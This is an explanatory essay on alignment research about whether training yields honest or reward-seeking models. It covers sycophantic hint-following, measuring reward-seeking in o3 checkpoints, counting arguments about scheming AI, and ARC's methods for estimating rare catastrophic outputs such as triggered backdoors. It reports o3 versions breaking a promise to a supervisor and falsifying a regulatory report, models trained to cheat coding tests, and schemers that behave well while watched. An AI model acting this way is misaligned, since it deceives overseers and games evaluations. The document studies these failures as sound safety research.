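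According to The Decoder, OpenAI researchers rewarded honesty directly by adding a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and transparent reasoning to the usual reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores a model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks covering subjects like deception, sycophancy and health, so the good behavior had spread to tasks outside the training data.

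This is evidence against the idea that honesty never generalizes beyond its training examples, but it is weaker evidence about which reporter the model learned. An honesty benchmark needs someone who can recognize an honest answer, so a model that has learned to give whatever answer its evaluator would approve of should also do well on it.

### A hint that is right half the time

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't necessarily make a model truthful. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model (half a billion parameters) on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The model got a reward for the correct answer, whatever the hint was.

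The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10 to 90 percent of the time. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. To measure sycophancy, they then asked 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match the hint.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. This is a clear case of models learning to follow human belief where it differs from the truth. Every reward was correct, so labeling mistakes can't explain the result.

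A model that always follows hints doesn't fit the training data. If half the hints are wrong, it gets half the training questions wrong, so its posterior probability under guess and check would be zero. Something other than the volume of hint-following functions must therefore have made the model follow hints.

### Why reward doesn't sample by volume

Soubki and colleagues explain the spread of such traits with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how strongly a response shows some trait, such as agreeing with the hint, and let T be the model's average score. An update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω. The change in the average is then

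ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the factor and the score before the update. If responses with the trait become more likely than average, the trait spreads, whether or not the reward had anything to do with it. Traits measured inside the network need an extra term, because an update can change how the network represents them.

For example, suppose a model can't do the arithmetic. It can follow the hint, which is right half the time, or guess among the four options, which is right a quarter of the time. It starts by following the hint in 20 percent of its answers, and each update multiplies the weight of a strategy by 1 plus a tenth of its average reward. Each update then multiplies the weight of following the hint by 1.05 and the weight of guessing by 1.025, so the odds in favor of following the hint grow by 2.4 percent. After 100 updates, the model follows the hint about 74 percent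 of the time.

In this example, doing the arithmetic would earn twice as much reward as following the hint. But the model never does the arithmetic, so no update can make it more likely. Soubki and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A trait correlated with reward became more common, but only if some of the responses already had it.

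The equation holds exactly, and its estimates closely matched the measured changes in the language models. However, computing ω requires comparing the model before and after an update, so the equation explains each training step but doesn't predict how the whole run will end.

Guess and check samples functions from the whole parameter space and discards any that make a single mistake. Reinforcement learning instead starts with the pretrained model's existing behaviors and strengthens those that score better than the alternatives, even if they are often wrong. A truthful reporter might therefore occupy most of the volume that fits the data and still never appear in reinforcement learning, if the pretrained model has no tendency to answer that way. Imitation of people is easier to reinforce because a model pretrained on human text already does it.

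If two strategies earn the same reward on every question, selection does not change their relative odds, at least in this simple picture where each strategy has its own weight. Bayesian updating also leaves the odds unchanged when two strategies fit the data equally well. With perfect labels, reward alone would not favor the human simulator over the translator, so which one is learned would depend on the starting odds.

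Variety in training can change this. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model of reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons about what will earn reward instead of learning a separate skill for each task. As training becomes more varied, reward-seeking can become dominant from a lower starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A simple calculation shows why variety can favor reward-seeking. Suppose reward-seeking starts at odds of one to a million against the separate skill for each task, and each update doubles the weight of any strategy that works on the task being trained. Twenty updates on one task double both weights twenty times, so the odds don't change. One update on each of twenty tasks also doubles the weight of reward-seeking twenty times, but doubles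 the weight of each separate skill only once, so the odds rise to about one to two. This assumes that reward-seeking learned on one task carries over completely to the others.

Random sampling would favor a general strategy here too, since twenty separate skills usually take more bits to describe than one rule that covers them all. But the posterior depends only on which functions fit the data, while the outcome of selection also depends on how often each task comes up and what the model was doing before.

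Volume may still influence reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to agents that learn from reward. It predicts that agents start with simple, high-regret policies, which earn much less reward than possible, and then move to more complex policies with lower regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while the estimated learning coefficient rose. A larger coefficient means a smaller volume, so the agent moved to smaller regions of parameter space as its performance improved.

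### Honesty that depends on the grader

A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them without asking questions that people can't answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed.

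Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards some behavior and a developer whose leadership wants the opposite, and the documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Describing both preferences matters because a model told only that the grader likes a certain coding style might reasonably infer that users like it too. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy the behavior.

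Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
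|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 early in the run and about 68 late in it. The effect also grew in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report. It grew for neutral choices of coding style too, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, although the increase was small or uncertain on some sets. When the documents set users against leadership and didn't mention the grader, the model's behavior changed much less over the run. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

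The researchers checked their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, though the one trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested models that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the effect of the grader's preference on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points, averaged over the three alternatives to the grader. In Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 to 15 points.

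A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader has most of what a human simulator needs. In particular, it represents what its evaluator wants, and a human simulator attached to the model could reuse that representation. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that other recent models have such representations. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward.

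The o3 results don't show that reward-seeking policies occupy more volume than honest ones. They come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The broken promises also concern whether the model used the tool, which people can easily check.

The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or it may not have absorbed the beliefs well enough to act on them.

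Researchers could try a similar test on ARC's reporter. They could train two copies of the whole system on documents that disagree about what the labelers believe, for instance whether they know that a certain trick can fool the camera, and then ask both copies about the same scene. A human simulator's answers should change with the labelers' supposed beliefs, while a translator's should stay the same because the diamond is equally safe in both cases. The researchers could therefore detect a human simulator without knowing where the diamond is.

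## Can a probability replace the worst-case standard?

Under ARC's worst-case standard, one plausible story of failure is enough to reject a training method. Under a probability standard, researchers would estimate p, the share of the posterior that belongs to bad models, and accept the method if p is small enough. The threshold would depend on how much harm a bad model could do. A p of one in a thousand might be tolerable for a system that sorts photographs, but not for one that runs a power grid.

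### Why ARC reasons about the worst case

ARC chose the worst-case standard partly because it speeds up research. Nobody can yet build the systems ARC worries about, so nobody can measure how often a training method would fail on them. But a researcher can work out on paper what a reporter would do if the predictor were a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues thought a real predictor would probably do something like Bayes-net inference alongside much else, and that the extra computation was unlikely to make an honest reporter easier to train.

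They also didn't want safety to depend on something that just happened to be true. More cameras or more attentive people might be enough to stop tampering, but they called this "at best an empirical contingency", which might no longer hold once the AI could carry out more sophisticated plans. They thought it dangerous for people to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. An estimate of p has the same weakness if it holds only for the network researchers measured it on. In the hypothetical comparison of the two reporters' description lengths, making the predictor slightly larger was enough to reverse the odds.

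The worst-case standard rejects too many methods. A breaker who needs only a plausible story of failure can reject a method that would go wrong once in a billion runs as readily as one that would go wrong every time. A standard that rejects both methods doesn't help developers choose between them, and developers have to choose because they are deploying AI systems now.

Christiano's recent guesses show the downside of waiting for a guarantee. In *returning to arc*, he gave a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. On those numbers, existing methods, which fail the worst-case standard, are more likely to hold up than ARC is to replace them. He added that methods that could work in principle may still fail because developers apply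 them badly.

The worst-case standard is easier to defend as a way of choosing research problems than as a test for deployment. Finding a way that a method could fail shows researchers where it is weak, even if the failure is unlikely, but a developer about to deploy a system also needs to know how likely the failure is.

### Counting schemers

One attempt to estimate the probability of learning a bad model by counting models led to a long dispute about scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defined a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer can give the right output on every training example and still behave badly elsewhere. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

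Carlsmith's concern starts from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal. If behaving well in training is a good way to gain power, an AI with any of a very wide range of long-term goals has a reason to do so. The goals that would make a non-schemer perform well are much more specific. According to the counting argument, more of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal. He found a looser version more convincing, in which training seems to have many ways of ending in scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone shows why training would avoid it.

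Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody that uses the same reasoning to conclude that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but it can overfit by doing almost anything on inputs outside the training set. Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. The network generalized even though practically all of these functions get most of the other problems wrong.

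Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favor one. Under this rule, the probability of a schemer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. It is 50 percent if the outcomes are "training produces a schemer" and "training doesn't", but nearly 100 percent if we list every possible schemer goal as a separate outcome.

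Hubinger agreed that counting functions leads to absurd results, but argued that a sound version counts programs or parameter settings. Suppose the points in a data set all lie on a line. Only one function is the line, while many functions memorize the points, because they can do anything elsewhere. But many programs compute the line, because one can take the shortest and pad it with comments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every program is exactly 1,000 bits long. If the line takes 50 bits, the other 950 can be padding, so 2^950 programs compute it. If memorizing the points takes 400 bits, only 600 are left to specify what happens elsewhere, so at most 2^600 programs memorize. Programs that compute the line therefore outnumber those that memorize by a factor of at least 10^105. The unit with 27 weight settings showed the same gap between counting functions and measuring volume.

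Belrose did not object to counting parameter settings, but she said that the most natural reading of the argument for scheming counts functions, and that versions that count parameters or programs are much weaker. Other critics pointed to a talk in which Hubinger counted essentially one model with exactly the goals its designers want, although countless parameter settings would compute the same function. Hubinger replied that the talk was simplified. He also said that nobody understands the parameter space of real networks well enough to do the counting effectively, and Belrose agreed. The two sides therefore more or less agree on what to count, but neither has produced a count.

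The number of schemer goals still matters in a count by volume, but only through its logarithm. Suppose a billion different goals would lead a model to scheme, and each takes as many bits to specify as the non-schemer's goal. Together they multiply the schemers' volume by a billion, which offsets about 30 bits of extra complexity. If a schemer also needs 50 bits of machinery for working out when to behave well and when to stop, schemers have about a millionth of the non-schemer's volume. If the machinery takes only 20 bits, they have about a thousand times as much volume as the non-schemer.

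Carlsmith guessed that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do counts against it substantially more than its simpler goal counts in its favor. Both kinds of model need detailed concepts such as honesty and reward, so a schemer saves bits only on how its goal points to a concept it already has. Belrose and Pope thought the biases of real networks also count against scheming. Networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This fits the results on random networks, though it may not apply to pretrained models. Christiano wrote in *returning to arc* that AI systems are already fully aware that people are evaluating them. If a model already has a clear internal signal for "this is a test", changing behavior in response to that signal is a simple function of the model's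 features, however subtle the signs in the text.

The parody is also weaker evidence about scheming than about overfitting. Carlsmith replied that giving overfitting some weight wasn't unreasonable before anyone had seen the results. Learning that SGD doesn't overfit doesn't necessarily make scheming unlikely if we still don't know SGD's other biases. Researchers learned that SGD doesn't overfit by testing networks on new examples, and a schemer would pass those tests.

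Belrose and Pope wrote that deep learning must be strongly biased toward networks that generalize as people want, or it would have no economic value. One commenter replied that people have also learned to predict how networks generalize. When a network learns the wrong thing, people work out what was missing from the data, collect more and train again. This process corrects only the failures people notice.

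### What a proven bound delivers

For ordinary overfitting, a theorem can turn volume into a guarantee. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a result from PAC-Bayes theory, a part of learning theory that limits the error of learners that pick functions at random according to some weighting. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) For a learner that samples from the posterior,

-ln(1 - ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m - 1).

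Here m is the number of training examples, U is the set of functions that fit all of them, and P(U) is the combined prior probability of those functions, written as P(S) in the formula for the posterior. The error ε is the probability that a function drawn from the posterior gives the wrong output on a new input from the same source as the training data. The inequality can fail if the choice of training examples is unlucky, but the probability of this is at most δ.

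A rough argument explains the main term. Even if functions with error ε filled the whole parameter space before training, only about (1 - ε)^m of the volume would fit m random examples. If P(U) is much larger than that, most of the volume that fits must belong to functions with lower error. Setting the two quantities equal gives -ln(1 - ε) = ln(1/P(U))/m, which is almost the bound without its allowance for bad luck.

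If ln(1/P(U)) = 1,500, a random network fits the training data with a probability of about 10^-651. With m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, ln(2m/δ) is the logarithm of two million, or about 14.5. The right-hand side is then 1,514.5/9,999, or about 0.151, so ε is at most 1 - e^(-0.151), or about 14 percent.

Suppose instead that there are two classes and the prior gives every labeling equal probability, as a look-up table with a separate weight for each input does. Then P(U) is 2^(-10,000), ln(1/P(U)) is about 6,931, and the bound on the error is about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The improvement from 50 to 14 percent comes entirely from the prior giving more volume to the right kind of function. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) with Gaussian processes and obtained relatively tight bounds that correlated well with the true error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To apply the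 bounds to trained networks, they had to assume that SGD samples the solutions nearly uniformly.

The problem for the SmartVault is that ε is an average error rate. Suppose one scene in a million involves tampering that no person can detect. A reporter that is wrong about all of those scenes and right about everything else has an error rate of one in a million, far below a limit of 14 percent. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 1.5 billion examples if ln(1/P(U)) stayed at 1,500, and more if it grew with the data set, as it normally would. If such tampering never occurs in the source of the training data, adding more examples from that source doesn't help.

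The theorem also measures error against the labels, so the direct translator counts as wrong wherever people would label a tampered scene "safe". Collecting more human labels would tighten the guarantee that the reporter's answers match the ones people would give.

### What a usable estimate would need

To calculate p, someone has to divide the functions that fit the training data into good and bad ones. New labeled examples are enough to identify functions that overfit. Sorting is harder for the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) reporters, because a person who could always recognize a false answer wouldn't need the reporter. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a "catastrophe detector", such as a group of AI systems that carefully investigate whether another model's outputs are suspicious. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

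Researchers could instead define a bad reporter by how it produces its answers. For example, they could estimate what share of reporters give different answers when the labelers' supposed beliefs change. This would cover human simulators but miss bad reporters that nobody has thought to describe.

The estimate also needs a prior, and researchers have no standard choice for pretrained models, though the choice could easily determine the answer. A prior over reporters with access to every layer, including the predictor's model of people, might favor the simulator even if a prior over reporters limited to a few layers favored the translator. For reinforcement learning, the estimate also depends on the model's starting behavior.

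If the acceptable risk is one in a billion, the available comparisons between SGD and the posterior don't cover functions that rare, and estimates of local volume may be too low by an unknown amount.

In a discussion under issue 159 of the Alignment Newsletter, one commenter complained that everyone was taking the similarity between SGD and random sampling too seriously. If GPT-3 is asked how many bonks are in a quoit, the similarity supports the prediction that it will answer in English rather than with random characters. But whether it answers "three" or says that the question is nonsense may depend on second-order effects, the smaller differences between SGD and random sampling. The commenter thought that most properties relevant to alignment depend on such effects.

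The same commenter acknowledged the possible reply that random sampling might strongly favor one of those two answers and SGD might favor it too. A second-order effect of about 3 bits, like SGD's on common functions in the digit experiments, is irrelevant if the posterior favors one reporter by 1,000 bits. But if the two reporters differ by only a few bits, as they might in a pretrained model, the choice of optimizer could decide between them.

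A calculated p is also only as reliable as the theory behind it. Suppose a calculation gives p = 10^-9, but there is a 1 percent chance that it rests on a false assumption and that nearly every trained model is bad. The overall chance of a bad model is then about 1 percent, and it would still be about 1 percent if the calculation gave 10^-12. ARC's breaker would still be useful, because stories of failure are a good way to find false assumptions.

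Developers also train many models. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand independent runs have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one bad model. Choosing among the runs by test results can further raise the chance of picking a bad one. Suppose a strict safety test passes only 10 percent of good models but every schemer, since schemers deliberately behave well on tests. Schemers would then make up about one in a hundred of the models that pass, up from one in a thousand of all the models trained.

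The SmartVault adds another kind of selection, because a search procedure chooses the plan. Suppose a reporter wrongly reports that the diamond is safe for one plan in a million. If the search considers ten million plans, the reporter will be wrong about roughly ten of them. A plan that rigs the camera can produce perfect footage, so those ten may look better than any plan that actually protects the diamond. The search would then pick one of them nearly every time, and the reporter would be wrong about almost every plan the vault carries out, even though its error rate on randomly chosen plans is one in a million.

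### Estimating rare outputs

ARC has since worked on probabilities itself, though on a different one. It starts with a single trained model and estimates how often that model would do something catastrophic:

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

M is the model, D is a distribution of inputs, and C is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. In this formula the model is fixed and the input is random, whereas in p the model is random and counts as good or bad as a whole. Averaging over both models and inputs would hide this difference, as three imaginary training methods show.

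| How the failures occur | Average failure rate | Chance that one model fails at least once in a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Every model fails on one input in a million | one in a million | 63% |
| One model in ten fails on one input in 100,000 | one in a million | 10% |
| One model in a million fails on every input | one in a million | 0.0001% |

Estimating the failure rate of a trained model avoids some of the difficulties with p, because it requires no prior over functions and no assumption that SGD resembles random sampling. It still requires a detector for bad outputs, and the choice of inputs matters just as much.

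In adversarial training, developers try to make a model safer by searching for inputs that cause bad behavior and training the model on them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses the deficiencies of this approach and explores ways to estimate the risk of bad behavior without finding such an input. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers testing it before then might never imitate 2032 convincingly enough to see it fail.

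*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the first experiments, which the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also describes. The researchers tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer with one, two or four layers would output a particular token next. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. For each distribution, the researchers chose 256 target tokens whose true probabilities, measured by brute force, were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method was limited to computation equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of the targets to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

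The most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output occurs only when three particular tokens appear, each with probability one in a thousand, so its true probability is 10^-9. If the new distribution gives each token a probability of one in ten, the output occurs once in a thousand draws. Because each token is now 100 times more common, each occurrence is weighted by one millionth, which brings the estimate back to 10^-9. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find which tokens to make more common. One version treated each position in the input separately and did better on the smaller models. Another took a random walk through whole inputs, which lets it find combinations of tokens, and did better on the larger ones.

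The alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target output. It doesn't need any input that produces that output. The best version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,000 samples give over four billion combinations.

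This method was the closest to ARC's theoretical ideas, and it did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. In *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a researcher who had worked on the agenda called this a negative result for the agenda, but not conclusive evidence against it. The experiments also covered only single-token outputs, which a developer could block with a filter, and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another.

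Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger a behavior, and a deceptive model may misbehave only on inputs that are practically impossible to find. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a string that looks random and that nobody can feasibly work backward from. Importance sampling would never find an input with one particular hash, but anyone who knows how a hash works can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a valid digital signature would present a similar problem. To detect such a model, the Alignment Research Center suggests estimating how often it would cause a catastrophe on an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. Catastrophes may be far too rare on this distribution for sampling to find, but an attacker or a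 change in circumstances could make them likely.

In 2025, ARC reorganized its work around doing better than random sampling. *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose the catastrophe detector outputs 1 only if three separate conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. Three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly, and multiplying them gives 10^-18. Direct sampling would need about 10^18 samples. The hard part is the analysis, because if the three conditions always occurred together, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10^12.

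ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has a fairly short explanation of its structure from which an algorithm can estimate the average output as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. The explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the algorithm has to use it. In a stronger version, researchers can find the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

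The algorithm must reason from structure and may not assume that the inputs it has checked are typical. Suppose it has no information about a network's structure, checks a hundred of the 2^n possible inputs, and finds that the output is 1 on each. Treating these as a random sample would give an estimated average of 1, but ARC's algorithm would add only 100/2^n to whatever the known structure implies. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, connects this rule with the failures that most concern ARC, which are too rare to show up in any test.

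ARC's first clear success was with random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary fully connected networks, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its algorithm estimates a network's expected output without running the network. It takes an approximate distribution for the values in one layer, works out the distribution this implies for the next layer, and tracks the main ways the values depart from a normal distribution.

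For a network with n units in each layer, the algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times as fast as sampling when n is large. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. It did even better on rare outputs. With about as much computation as N samples would take, it could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent, while the N samples themselves would be nearly useless for estimating them.

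These methods don't yet work on trained networks, which are the ones that could be dangerous. Random weights keep the values in each layer close to normally distributed, but training can create complicated dependencies that the algorithm doesn't account for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes updating a list of the important dependencies at every step of training. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which introduced a contest for estimation methods that use a model's internals, acknowledged that good methods are hard to design even for tiny trained models and that ARC's work on random networks was still incomplete.

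Other work estimates risk more directly, using real language models. They usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. This risk matters when people query a model billions of times a day, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, proposes a way to measure it. *Predicting rare LLM failures* describes a shortcut in which researchers use an interpolated version of the model that fails often, measure how the failure rate changes with the degree of interpolation, and extrapolate to the original model. The logarithm of the failure rate fell along a nearly straight line in the cases tested, but according to the post, this pattern may not hold elsewhere. A model that fails only in response to a rare signal would probably be an exception.

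If ARC's methods work on trained networks, they might also reduce the need for a detector that recognizes every false answer. In *returning to arc*, Christiano argued that someone who understood why a model's answers are accurate in training could predict when they would stop being accurate, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. If a reporter's answers were accurate because they matched what people would conclude from the footage, the explanation would show that it is a human simulator, even if nobody could check its answers. Christiano thinks that such explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the model.
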